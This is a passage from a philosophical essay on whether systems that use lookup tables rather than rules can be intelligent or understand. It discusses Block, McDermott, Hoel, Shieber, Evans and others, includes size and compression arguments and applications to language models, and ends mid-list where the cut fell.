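### Where did the table come from?

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks how such a table could come to contain the right entries. He is writing about consciousness, but the question also matters for intelligence. Almost every possible table of this size contains nonsense, so one that produces philosophy papers needs an explanation.

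If someone computed the entries from a complete description of a human brain, Yudkowsky says, the table is like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness only because somebody is at the other end. If a machine instead produced tables at random and someone chose the one that worked, that choice explains the table's success. A philosopher might insist that the right table turned up by pure luck. Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher has then done the choosing, by picking this table out of all the possible ones for us to imagine. He accepts that a table that really arose by chance would not be conscious.

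Yudkowsky is right that the table's success needs an explanation, and that the lookup mechanism alone doesn't provide one. But the origin of an ability doesn't settle who has it now. Pupils who learned long division from a teacher can still do it themselves. Yudkowsky says that if a chatbot remixes what people have written about consciousness, the conscious beings involved are those people. Human writing likewise explains much of what language models can do, but this is equally true of a model that has stored phrases and one that has learned a rule from them.

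### Can a compiler turn a mind into a table?

McDermott disputes the claim that Block's machine is obviously unintelligent. He first rules out the way Block fills the table. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, everyone would call it cheating. If a crowd of actors each prepared a reply to one possible next remark, and the machine sent whichever reply fit, the judge would still be talking to actors, only with a short delay. The actors could prepare replies two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually for the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough for the replies to count as the machine's own. His second ground rule is therefore that nobody may create the table by acting out the conversations.

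Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on other people's intelligence. But he thought the two differed in an important way, because the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, while his programmers never do. McDermott's crowd of actors makes this difference look less important.

The third ground rule is that a computer program could possibly model everything about a person's mind except conscious experience. Anyone who rejects this already thinks no program could be intelligent, and doesn't need Block's table to reach that conclusion.

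McDermott then starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, replies, updates its stored beliefs and waits for the next remark. He proves that standard techniques for optimizing programs can turn it into a table. We can see the idea in a program that multiplies a number from 1 to 12 by eight, by starting at zero and adding 8 that many times:

1. Give the program a separate branch for each of the twelve possible inputs.
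2. In the branch for 7, the number of additions is now fixed, so carry them out in advance and replace them with the result, 56.
3. Do the same in the other branches. What remains is a table with twelve entries.

For Aunt Bertha, each branch contains the next round of the conversation, so the optimizer has to repeat the procedure inside every branch until the full hour of conversation is covered. After that, her stored beliefs are no longer needed, because the replies already reflect every effect those beliefs could have had.

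None of these changes affects the program's outputs, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too, so we can't simply dismiss the possibility that Block's machine is intelligent.

In the small example, however, the optimizer does all the adding and the finished table does none. To fill in Aunt Bertha's table, the optimizer similarly has to compute how her model would respond in every possible conversation. If running the model counts as thinking, most of the thinking takes place then. Yudkowsky makes a related point when he says that computing such a table from a brain would create an unimaginable number of people, some of them in terrible pain. The optimizer seems to do much the same job as the actors McDermott has ruled out, although he calls the optimization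 mindless and it requires no insight into what Aunt Bertha is saying.

Thinking could also be lost gradually, without a clear stopping point, just as a man can go bald without any particular hair making the difference. McDermott considers the objection that thinking gradually gives way to mere dispositions to reply. He answers that in a single hour with finitely many possible inputs, we could in principle translate every claim about Aunt Bertha's beliefs into a very long claim about how she would reply. This shows that a behaviourist can describe her beliefs in terms of replies, but Block denies that having the right replies is enough for having the beliefs.

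McDermott's point about diagrams is more convincing. A digital computer that runs for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, so one could draw all its possible conversations as a tree, just like those of Block's machine. The tree doesn't show how the computer gets from one state to the next, which might involve very complex reasoning. So we can't conclude that a system is trivial just because all its replies could be written in a table.

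### What the argument shows about functions

If Block is right, two systems can have exactly the same input-output pairs when only one of them is intelligent. This counts against the inflating argument, which claims that understanding consists only in having the right function, but only if understanding requires intelligence in Block's sense. Someone could hold that his machine understands the conversation without having any thoughts.

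Block concludes only that at least one kind of processing, the kind in his machine, is not enough for intelligence. His argument doesn't show that intelligence requires human-like processing. He imagines a different group of Martians, who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

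Block's example also doesn't support the deflating argument's first premise, that a learned system is essentially a table of its examples. Block stipulates that his machine is a table. Whether a trained network resembles that machine depends on how the network works, and people who accept everything Block says can still disagree about it.

Block didn't think that using a rule instead of a table was enough to make a system intelligent either. At the end of the paper, he describes a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It has no table of conversations and could keep replying for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block suspects that it isn't intelligent, because even when its replies are philosophical, it is calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. He only sketches an argument for this, and many philosophers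 would disagree.

### Replacing a language model with a table

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses lookup tables to argue that no scientifically useful theory could count present-day language models as conscious. The conclusion is about consciousness rather than understanding.

Hoel says we test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with our inferences. The theory predicts a system's experience based on its internal workings. We infer that experience from the system's behaviour, such as its reports, without relying on any theory of consciousness. If a theory is only that whatever acts conscious is conscious, its predictions can never disagree with our inferences. Hoel calls such a theory trivial because no experiment could count against it.

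His argument then depends on replacing the model with a table:

1. For any language model with fixed parameters, there is a lookup table that gives the same outputs.
2. Because the outputs are the same, we must infer the same experiences in both.
3. If a theory says that both are conscious, it must be relying on the outputs alone, because a table has nothing else to rely on. The theory is then trivial.
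4. If a theory says that the model is conscious and the table is not, its prediction changes while our inference stays the same. The theory is then false.

So no theory that is both non-trivial and unrefuted can imply that the model is conscious. Hoel assumes that the true theory of consciousness is not trivial and concludes that the model is not conscious. His full proof also places a network with a single hidden layer between the model and the table.

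The weak point is the claim that we must infer the same about both systems. A teacher who finds the answer key in a student's bag no longer infers that the student understood the material, although the answers on the test are the same. Hoel excludes information about a system's insides from our inferences because he wants them to be neutral between theories. The odd result, in the fourth step, is that a theory that calls the model conscious and the table not conscious counts as refuted, even though it is right about the table on Hoel's own view. It is refuted only because it disagrees with an inference that hardly anybody would make once they knew they were dealing with a table.

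Hoel also has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that people aren't conscious. He thinks people differ from their possible replacements in many more ways than language models differ from theirs, and he bases his solution on continual learning. People change as they learn, while a deployed model's parameters stay fixed. But Block's machine takes the whole conversation as input, so it can repeat a name the judge mentioned half an hour earlier. Over a limited time, a large enough table could match the outputs of a person who is learning, so anyone whose theory depends on learning must explain why such a table doesn't refute it too.

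In June 2026 the blogger julianrdcosta objected, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, that an abstract table has no behaviour. Only a physical table can give outputs, and a table for even a fairly small language model wouldn't fit in the galaxy. Nobody could observe one, so there would be no inference to conflict with the theory's prediction.

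A reply printed below the post, apparently by Hoel, says that the table doesn't have to be buildable. If we could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, we wouldn't keep the theory just because the machine was too expensive to build. The reply adds that the table is only the simplest example, and that a network with one hidden layer or the shortest program with the same outputs would also work.

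The reply is right that we can know the table's outputs without building it, since they are the model's outputs by definition. But Hoel's paper treats language models differently from people partly because known methods could in principle construct the models' replacements. If size doesn't matter, julianrdcosta argues, we may as well consider the equally unbuildable tables for people. The other replacements don't fully solve the problem either. A one-layer network with a separate unit for every possible input would be about as impossible to build as the table. The shortest program would be no longer than the model's own, but it might work in much the same way as the model, so it is far from obvious that it would be as empty as a table.

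The blogger also concludes that any real machine that converses as well as a modern language model must have some non-trivial structure inside, because a complete table of its replies would be too large to exist. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether Hoel's thought experiment is legitimate.

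## When size rules out a table

A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries, one up to 100 × 100 has 10,000, and one up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million. The box that multiplies by repeated addition can use the same instructions for all three ranges, though larger numbers take it longer and need more working space. So if we know how much a machine can store, we can sometimes rule out a table without opening the machine.

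### The shortest possible table

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood worked out how short a table can be. Suppose a black box has given the right output for *N* different inputs. If it is a table, it must hold at least those *N* inputs and their *N* outputs, which fill 2*N* cells. Harwood allows the table to abbreviate its entries, provided each input-output pair keeps its own row. A small program translates the inputs and outputs into short binary codes and back.

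The most common entries should get the shortest codes, but not every code can be short, because the machine has to tell where one code ends and the next begins. A code of length *l* adds 2⁻ˡ to a total that can't exceed 1, so a one-digit code adds a half and a two-digit code a quarter. This limit is called the Kraft–McMillan inequality.

Let *nᵢ* be the number of times that entry *i* occurs in the table. Shortening its code slightly saves space in proportion to *nᵢ* and uses extra budget in proportion to the share the code already has. In the best arrangement, the saving per unit of budget must be the same for every entry, or we could save space by moving some budget to another entry. So each entry's share is proportional to *nᵢ*. Since the *nᵢ* add up to 2*N* and the shares add up to 1, entry *i* gets the share *nᵢ*/2*N*, which makes its code log₂(2*N*/*nᵢ*) bits long. The whole table then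 takes at least

*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(2*N*/*nᵢ*)

bits, where the sum runs over the different entries. If no entry occurs twice, this is 2*N* log₂(2*N*). A real table will be longer, because codes have whole-number lengths and the box also needs a program to encode, search and decode.

The eight times table from 1 to 12 has 24 cells. Only the number 8 occurs twice, as an input and as the output for 1. The two cells containing 8 take about 3.6 bits each and the other 22 take about 4.6 each, so the table needs at least 108 bits.

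Harwood's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of a string of binary digits. Suppose a box that seems to compute it contains 8,000 bits in all, and no string occurs twice among the tests and answers. A table of 412 pairs would need at least 7,982 bits, and a table of 413 pairs at least 8,004, so after 413 correct answers we know the box is not a table.

We don't know that the box computes the intended function, because it might do something else with strings that nobody has tried. Similarly, a program for quus is only slightly longer than one for plus, and the two agree on all 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57. Testing all of those pairs could show that a short program is not a table, but it could not show which of the two functions the program computes.

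The bound also depends on Harwood's definition, in which a table stores its inputs. A multiplication table doesn't need "7 × 8" printed next to 56, because the entry's position shows the input. Stored by position, the eight times table needs only its twelve outputs, or about 43 bits, so counting only the outputs is safer. In the discussion below the post, Harwood accepts a related point, that ruling out lookups anywhere in a program depends on how many different outputs the program gives.

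### Sums of two ten-digit numbers

There are 10¹⁰ numbers with up to ten digits, so a complete table of the sums of two such numbers has 10²⁰ entries. Each sum takes about 34 bits, so the table takes about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits. Leaving out one of each pair like 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 only halves this.

Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much the models retained. Their models were far smaller than the largest in use, so applying the figure to those is an extrapolation.

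At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 10¹¹ of these sums, if it stored nothing else. The chance that a randomly chosen sum is among them would be about one in a billion. Even if each parameter is a 16-bit number and the model could use every bit for storage, the chance would be only about one in 200 million. So if such a model, working without a calculator, gets even one random sum in a hundred right, stored answers explain almost none of its success.

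This defeats the deflating argument if "table" means a strict table, but a smoothed table is harder to rule out. A mechanism could store only the sums of multiples of a million, which takes about 10⁸ entries, and interpolate between them. Because a sum rises evenly with each of the two numbers, the interpolated answers would be exactly right. But to interpolate, the mechanism must work out how far each number is from its stored neighbour and add on the differences, so the smoothing would itself be doing the addition.

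### Adding twenty numbers by the book

The computer scientist Hector Levesque used a longer sum to attack Searle's argument about the room with the Chinese instruction book. Some critics, like Egan later, credited the room as a whole with understanding. Searle replied that he could memorize the book and still understand nothing. Levesque (2009) argues in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that this depends on what is in the book.

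Levesque imagines a person who can't add but has to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number gives the chapter, the second the section, and after the twentieth the reader arrives at the answer. Levesque agrees that someone using this book is not adding. But the book has 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if there are 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, as he generously assumes, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A book with 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer for a random list.

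Book B is a pamphlet with four short procedures and the same table of 100 digit sums that children use. To add 7 to 158, for example, the reader looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, looks up the 1 from 15 and the 5 from 158 and finds 06, then looks up the 1 from 158 and the 0 from 06 and finds 01. The final digits of these results, taken in reverse order, give 165. Other procedures repeat this for a column of twenty digits and then move left. Levesque claims that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of numbers and don't know they are adding.

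Levesque is right about Book A, and he admits that this doesn't exclude a trickier book that gives the right sums without teaching anyone to add. His step back to Searle is less secure, because he says he doesn't need to distinguish between speaking a language, understanding it and being intelligent. Searle could accept that the person with Book B adds, as a pocket calculator does, and still deny that either understands addition.

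### How long a table could keep talking

Block's conversation table has the same problem, and Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how soon it would run out of space. He accepts that Block is right in principle, but thinks a judge who relies on behaviour alone can still expose such a machine, with a tiny chance of error.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. If a system can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A good result on a sample is therefore strong evidence of a general ability.

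A table that covers half of all possible conversations must grow exponentially with their length, though one that covers only the sampled conversations could be quite small. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a number that takes about 670 binary digits to write. English carries roughly one bit per character, so after about 140 words, or less than a minute of normal speech, there are too many possible conversations for a table the size of the universe. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would be too small after about 800 words.

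A table of that size would also be too slow, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber (2014) accounted for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the longest test a table could pass fell from 37 seconds to 27. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds. Better hardware would help very little. By his figures, speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second requires about 100,000 times as much storage.

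The result depends on the judge asking unpredictable questions. Shieber points out that a transcript proves nothing to anyone but the judge, since the judge may have kept to topics the programmers had prepared for.

He also describes a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, the method Block's Jones used against the grandmasters. The program is far too short to be a table, so ruling out a table doesn't rule out every other way of appearing intelligent without being intelligent. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test is enough for intelligence.

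### Does it matter that the table can't exist?

Block's answer was that one conceivable exception refutes a definition. A definition of a prime number would be bad even if it failed only for one number too long to write down. Levesque compares Book A to a perpetual motion machine and says that calling it possible in principle is vacuous. That is a good reply to anyone who says Searle, or any real computer, could rely on such a book, but it doesn't answer Block's objection to defining understanding as giving the right outputs.

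Block thought the laws of physics allowed his machine, since matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe. Shieber replies that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter is divided. If he is right, the machine is physically impossible. But the definition still fails, because it implies that the machine would be intelligent if it existed.

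One way to exclude the table is to include size in the definition of intelligence. McDermott reports a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program must be reasonably small to count as intelligent. A fixed limit would be arbitrary, though. Shieber's version instead requires the system to be able to converse sensibly for at least as many bits as the logarithm of its storage capacity. A complete table for conversations of *n* bits needs more than 2ⁿ bits of storage, so it always falls short, if only slightly, however large the universe. Accepting such a condition means conceding that outputs alone are not enough, as Block had already said about a similar proposal.

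*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives an example that makes it look more natural to include a condition on size in the definition of a mental ability. When it was written, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Someone could have tried to beat the record by announcing "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That number exists, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would say that we know it. Aaronson suggests that we know the record prime but not the larger one because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime, and no method proven to be fast for the larger one.

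He calls a method "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². The number of steps in an exponential method grows like 2ⁿ. If the everyday concept of knowing a number depends on this distinction, the concept of understanding might plausibly depend on it too, though the example doesn't prove that it does.

Aaronson uses the table mainly against people who argue that no computer could ever pass a strict Turing test. The mathematician Roger Penrose based such an argument on the limits of what computers can prove. Aaronson assumes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table like Block's would then pass the test, so a program that passes must exist in the mathematical sense. Aaronson says Penrose would have done better to claim that every such program must be exponentially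 inefficient and that the table is close to the best possible. Nobody has proved that claim, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics. Anyone who thinks the brain works like an efficient computer already has a reason to reject the claim.

### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes size part of the definition from the start. The "intelligence density" of a system *S* is

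*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

where *C* is the length of a complete description of the system, including its stored data, and *N* is the number of independent outputs it can give. Two outputs are independent if having one of them doesn't help us describe the other more briefly. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if *N* grows without limit as the domain gets larger while *C* stays the same.

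A table with *m* entries of *b* bits has a density of log₂ *m*/(*mb*), which approaches zero as the table grows. For the 100 products of two digits, Choi counts 700 bits and gets a density of about 0.01. With another 100 bits of rules for carrying, the same table can multiply numbers of any length. For two *n*-digit numbers, the density is then about 6.6*n*/800, which passes 1 at around 120 digits and keeps rising. Block's machine, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and Choi concludes that it memorizes and doesn't know.

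Some of Choi's other verdicts are harder to accept. In his view, a circuit that adds *n*-bit numbers computes sums but doesn't know addition, because adding longer numbers requires a circuit with more parts. By this standard, the eight-row adding table described earlier knows addition if a machine uses it in a loop, but 64 copies of it side by side do not. Choi also doesn't include the paper a person writes on in the person's description. Someone with pencil and paper could use the 64-bit circuit repeatedly to add numbers of any length, so the verdict depends on what we count as part of the system.

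The definition also leaves out correctness, which Choi treats as a separate question. A program that repeats whatever anyone types has a fixed length and can produce unlimited independent outputs, so it meets the same condition as the multiplication program. It arguably knows how to copy, but few people would call that intelligence. Choi counts language models among the systems that know, because their parameters stay fixed while the text they can produce has no limit, but the copying program suggests that this condition is easy to meet. He reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to build or change a procedure, which the definition isn't meant to cover and which he leaves for later work.

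### Functions with no short rule

We can use size to tell a rule from a table only if the function has a short rule. Most functions don't, as the earlier count of ten-input tables showed for descriptions in general. Claude Shannon found something similar for electrical circuits in 1949. According to Choi, he proved that almost all yes-or-no functions of *n* binary inputs need a circuit whose size is roughly proportional to 2ⁿ/*n*.

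The proof works by counting. With 20 inputs, a table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, so the number of functions is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. Suppose we build circuits from gates that each turn two binary digits into one. There are 16 kinds of gate. In a circuit with *s* gates, each of a gate's two inputs comes from one of the other gates or one of the 20 original inputs, so there are at most

(16(*s* + 20)²)ˢ

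different circuits. For 30,000 gates, that is about 2 to the power of 1,012,000. This is an enormous number, but it covers fewer than one function in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰. Almost every function of 20 inputs therefore needs more than 30,000 gates. A circuit that adds two ten-digit binary numbers also has 20 inputs, and it needs only about 50.

Even the 30,000-gate circuit takes about as many bits to describe as the table contains, because specifying each gate's type and the sources of its inputs takes more than 30 bits.

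For most functions, then, neither a person nor a machine can do much better than a table. Levesque observes that we simply memorize that V stands for five in Roman numerals, that the French for "dog" is *chien*, and that 8 × 7 = 56. Nobody thinks less of a French speaker for having memorized the vocabulary. Relying on a table counts against a system only where there was a rule to find.

### Part calculation, part lookup

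In the discussion of his post, Harwood considers a program that squares the last digit of a number. The program calculates the last digit, then looks up its square in a ten-entry table. Given 7,358, it finds 8 and returns 64. Harwood says that this program really computes the function, because it handles every whole number and its first step captures something true about the function. A commenter replies that which algorithm a program uses matters more than whether we call it a table, and Harwood sees no substantial disagreement between them.

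A similar mixture could pass the test with ten-digit sums. The model would split each number into two blocks of five digits and store the sum of every possible pair of blocks. That takes 10¹⁰ entries of about 17 bits, or roughly 5 per cent of what a trillion-parameter model could hold on the estimate by Morris and colleagues. The model would look up the sum of the right-hand blocks, then that of the left-hand blocks, and carry 1 if necessary. The same procedure could add numbers of any length if it ran in a loop.

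Almost all of this machine's storage is a table, but the machine as a whole is not a table of answers, and by Choi's definition it knows addition. A tester who saw only correct answers could not distinguish it from a child who uses the school routine with a hundred stored sums. A wrong entry would reveal the difference. If the child believed that 7 + 8 is 16, about one in ten of the child's ten-digit sums would be wrong, whereas a single wrong entry in the machine's table would spoil about one in five billion.

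## Which accounts of understanding make the difference matter

When all their entries are right, the child with a hundred single-digit sums and the machine with ten billion stored sums give the same answers. If understanding addition just means giving the right answers, they understand it equally well. Philosophers who disagree have looked for the difference in how the answers depend on one another inside the system, how compactly the system stores information, whether it can explain anything, and whether its symbols mean anything to it. Whether a system uses a table or a rule matters on only some of these accounts.

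### Appropriate responses

On the behavioural account, a system understands if it responds appropriately. Egan defended this view against Smithers on the Humanist list, crediting the idea to Daniel Dennett and others. A tourist with a phrasebook can respond appropriately for a minute or two, so the account has to require appropriate responses to anything people might say, as Block's improved definition of intelligence does.

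The account's main attraction is that it applies the same standard to people and machines. Egan also argues from his point about single neurons that critics who inspect a network's parameters are looking in the wrong place, and he concludes that the inner workings don't matter. That conclusion doesn't follow. Between the single neuron and the behaviour of the whole person there is a procedure that leads from inputs to outputs, and the table box and the adding box differ in this procedure. The procedure can matter even if no single gear understands multiplication.

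Smithers had explained the day before why he cares about the difference. He says his robot understood its whistled language, including its own utterances, which it used to keep track of the exchange and form expectations about what would come next. In his view, ChatGPT has nothing comparable because it has no means of representing knowledge. But training teaches a language model to form expectations about what comes next, so his case depends on his claim that ChatGPT cannot represent knowledge.

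Egan was also willing to argue about GPT-3's inner workings. GPT-3 represents each token by a list of about 12,000 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 12,000 dimensions. Smithers had asked him to name the 12,000 meanings that the dimensions stood for, each at right angles to all the others. Egan replied that the arrows for different meanings only need to be nearly at right angles, say between 88 and 92 degrees, and that the space has room for far more than 12,000 such arrows. He is right about the geometry, but he didn't need this argument if inner workings don't matter.

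On Egan's behavioural account, a table and a rule with the same outputs never differ in understanding. The hardest case for this account is Block's machine, which Egan would have to credit with understanding the conversation. He can do so consistently, though few people would agree with him.

### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans described a tiny language that someone could know either as a list of sentences or through the meanings of its words. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, which makes 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

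One theory of this language has 100 clauses, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 clauses. Ten give the people the names stand for, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if the person named has the property the predicate expresses. To interpret *Ga*, we look up *a* and find John, look up *G* and find happy, and conclude that the sentence is true if John is happy. The two theories agree on all 100 sentences, so a fluent speaker's use of the language fits both.

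Evans proposed that a speaker knows a theory tacitly, without being able to state it, if the speaker has a separate disposition for each of its clauses. By a disposition he meant a real state of the speaker that causes the understanding, not a summary of what the speaker would do. According to Wright (1986), the form of the right theory therefore depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions. A speaker with the list has 100 such states, one for each sentence, so *Fa* and *Ga* have no state in common. In a speaker who knows the words, the state for *a* plays a part in understanding ten sentences.

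We can tell these speakers apart by how they learn. Someone who learns by the list has to learn each of the 100 sentences separately. Someone who learns word by word, and already expects predicates to come first, can understand all 100 after learning only ten well-chosen sentences, such as *Fa*, *Gb* and so on, in which each word occurs once.

They also forget differently. If damage destroys the state for *a*, a speaker who relies on words loses all ten sentences about John. If a speaker with the list forgets ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten share a word is about 1 in 866 billion. This evidence is weaker if the damage isn't random. If the list is stored as a grid, with the sentences about John in one row, losing that row could look like forgetting a name. But then the sentences containing *F* would be spread over all ten rows, and it would be hard to explain how damage could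 remove exactly those.

The speaker who knows the words still depends on a table of 20 entries, because nothing about the letter *a* suggests John. The speaker with the list also knows what the sentences mean, just as many English speakers know what *c'est la vie* means without knowing that *vie* means life. But they don't understand how the phrase gets its meaning, so they can't understand *vie* in a new sentence. On the structural account, then, a table and a rule with the same outputs differ in understanding, even when the domain is finite and no new sentences are left to test.

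### Rival grammars and neural networks

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is a fact about which unspoken rules a speaker follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes his example of two English grammars, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar and boys at another from the new one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

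We know which grammar guides which boys because we know what their schools taught. Native speakers usually learned no grammar explicitly, so Quine asked what could make it true that one set of rules guides them and an equivalent set does not. Evans answered that equivalent rules can predict different patterns of learning and forgetting. In 1987 Martin Davies applied the idea to a finer difference, between the theory with 21 clauses and one with 20. The 20-clause theory has no general clause for combining predicates with names, because each predicate's clause includes that rule. If a speaker has a separate state for the general clause, losing it would make all 100 sentences unintelligible while leaving the meanings of the words intact. In a speaker who fits the 20-clause theory, no single loss would have that effect.

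Some rival rules will still be impossible to tell apart because they describe the same causes in different words. This seems harmless, since Quine's doubt is serious only if it also covers rules that would show up as different causes, and the evidence can decide between those rules.

Davies later asked whether a neural network could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions with a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

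1. The inputs and outputs have meanings, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Outputs that belong together have a common cause. All the sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris depend on one mechanism in the network.
3. Inputs that belong together share some physical feature that brings this mechanism into play.

A network that has memorized each sentence separately fails the second condition, though it may give the same answers. We can find out which kind of network we have by changing one mechanism inside it. If the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower change, they had a common cause, but if only one changes, the network had stored that answer separately.

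Davies thought ordinary neural networks fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that varies with the context, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may share no exact pattern. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models represent inputs with similar meanings by similar patterns. But similarity alone doesn't guarantee a common cause, since separate mechanisms could process two similar patterns. Her argument therefore relies on experiments in which researchers changed a fact stored in a model and found that its answers to reworded prompts changed too. She calls this evidence preliminary.

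A more basic objection is that tacit knowledge may not be knowledge. Equations describe how a cyclist stays upright, but the cyclist needn't know them. Evans denied that tacit knowledge consists of ordinary beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes, while the state for *a* only helps its owner interpret sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the many uses of a belief with a woman who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies.

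Evans can answer that understanding a language consists in interpreting sentences, so his account needs nothing more. That is reasonable for language, but it doesn't extend easily to cases like understanding why bridges collapse, where we expect people to use what they understand in many ways. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

### Understanding as compression

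In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed an account of understanding that covers more than language. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. Newton's laws and a few measurements let an astronomer work out where the planets were on any date, but someone who has memorized a list of positions knows only those on the list.

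The account explains why memorizing facts doesn't add up to understanding, and why understanding comes in degrees. But whether a table or a rule is shorter depends on the domain. The twelve products in the eight times table, stored in order at eight bits each, take 96 bits, the same as twelve typed characters. In most programming languages the instructions for adding eight repeatedly would be longer, so the table is shorter if larger numbers are never needed. The 144 products in the full multiplication table take 1,152 bits, and a program for repeated addition should fit into less. By this measure the table box understands the eight times table at least as well as the adding box, but understands the full multiplication table less well. A defender of the account could say that understanding multiplication always involves larger numbers, but that changes the domain, and the table box then no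 longer has the same outputs as the adding box.

A student who has memorized *n*(*n* + 1)/2 raises a harder problem. The student can add the numbers from 1 to any *n* with a short formula but may have no idea why it works. Someone who knows the proof, in which the numbers are written forwards in one row and backwards in the next and then added in columns, seems to understand more with a longer representation. Wilkenfeld's defenders can reply that the proof yields more information. The same method also gives 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, for example. Each of the four columns adds up to 19, so the sum is half of 76, or 38. The student with the formula would need another formula to do this. This reply works well when an explanation covers further cases that are useful in the context. It is less convincing if we only want to know why the formula holds.

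The adding box is another awkward case, because it compresses multiplication but few people would say that it understands multiplication. Wilkenfeld also requires some information about which information is relevant. This excludes the box, which has no such information, but it also means that length alone doesn't determine whether something understands.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) applies a related account to neural networks. A system has what Freeborn calls systematic understanding of some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably linked to the target, and supports reliable predictions. Following Dennett, Freeborn counts a regularity as real if some finite procedure describes the data more briefly than a full list and predicts them better than chance. On this account, a system that only memorizes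 its training data has no systematic understanding. Freeborn intends the definition to replace the everyday notion with a precise one rather than analyze it.

One of his networks has about 700 parameters. He trained it on 262,144 points to represent a landscape with ripples, a central peak and a crater. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has less than a tenth of a bit for each training point, so it can't have stored the points one by one. But the landscape also has a one-line formula, with a term each for the ripples, the peak and the crater. Changing just two numbers in the formula moves the crater. The network builds the same shape from many flat pieces, and moving the crater would probably mean adjusting parameters all over the network.

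On the compression account, the network therefore understands the landscape better than a table does and less well than someone with the formula. Freeborn thinks this is typical. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, networks often have real understanding, but their internal variables don't match the natural ones, they don't reduce their subject to explicit basic principles, and they unify it only weakly, through fragments that each work in only one area. That would explain why the same model can surpass experts at one task and fail at an easier one. He doesn't apply this conclusion to language models, because he thinks we would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

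### Explaining why

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines that aliens give us an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but never explains anything. Suppose we describe a spaceship design, and the oracle predicts that it will explode on take-off. To improve the design, we need to know why it would explode, and the oracle can't tell us. We could try one design after another, but Deutsch points out that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

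Deutsch concludes that science aims at explanation and that prediction isn't enough. It makes no difference to his argument whether the oracle looks its predictions up or calculates them. A perfect rule for predicting the results of experiments would explain them no better than a perfect table. Deutsch thus disagrees with anyone who thinks that a system understands once it calculates its answers instead of looking them up.

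Alison Hills lists what more we might ask for in "Understanding Why" (2016). If *q* is the reason why *p*, then someone who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances:

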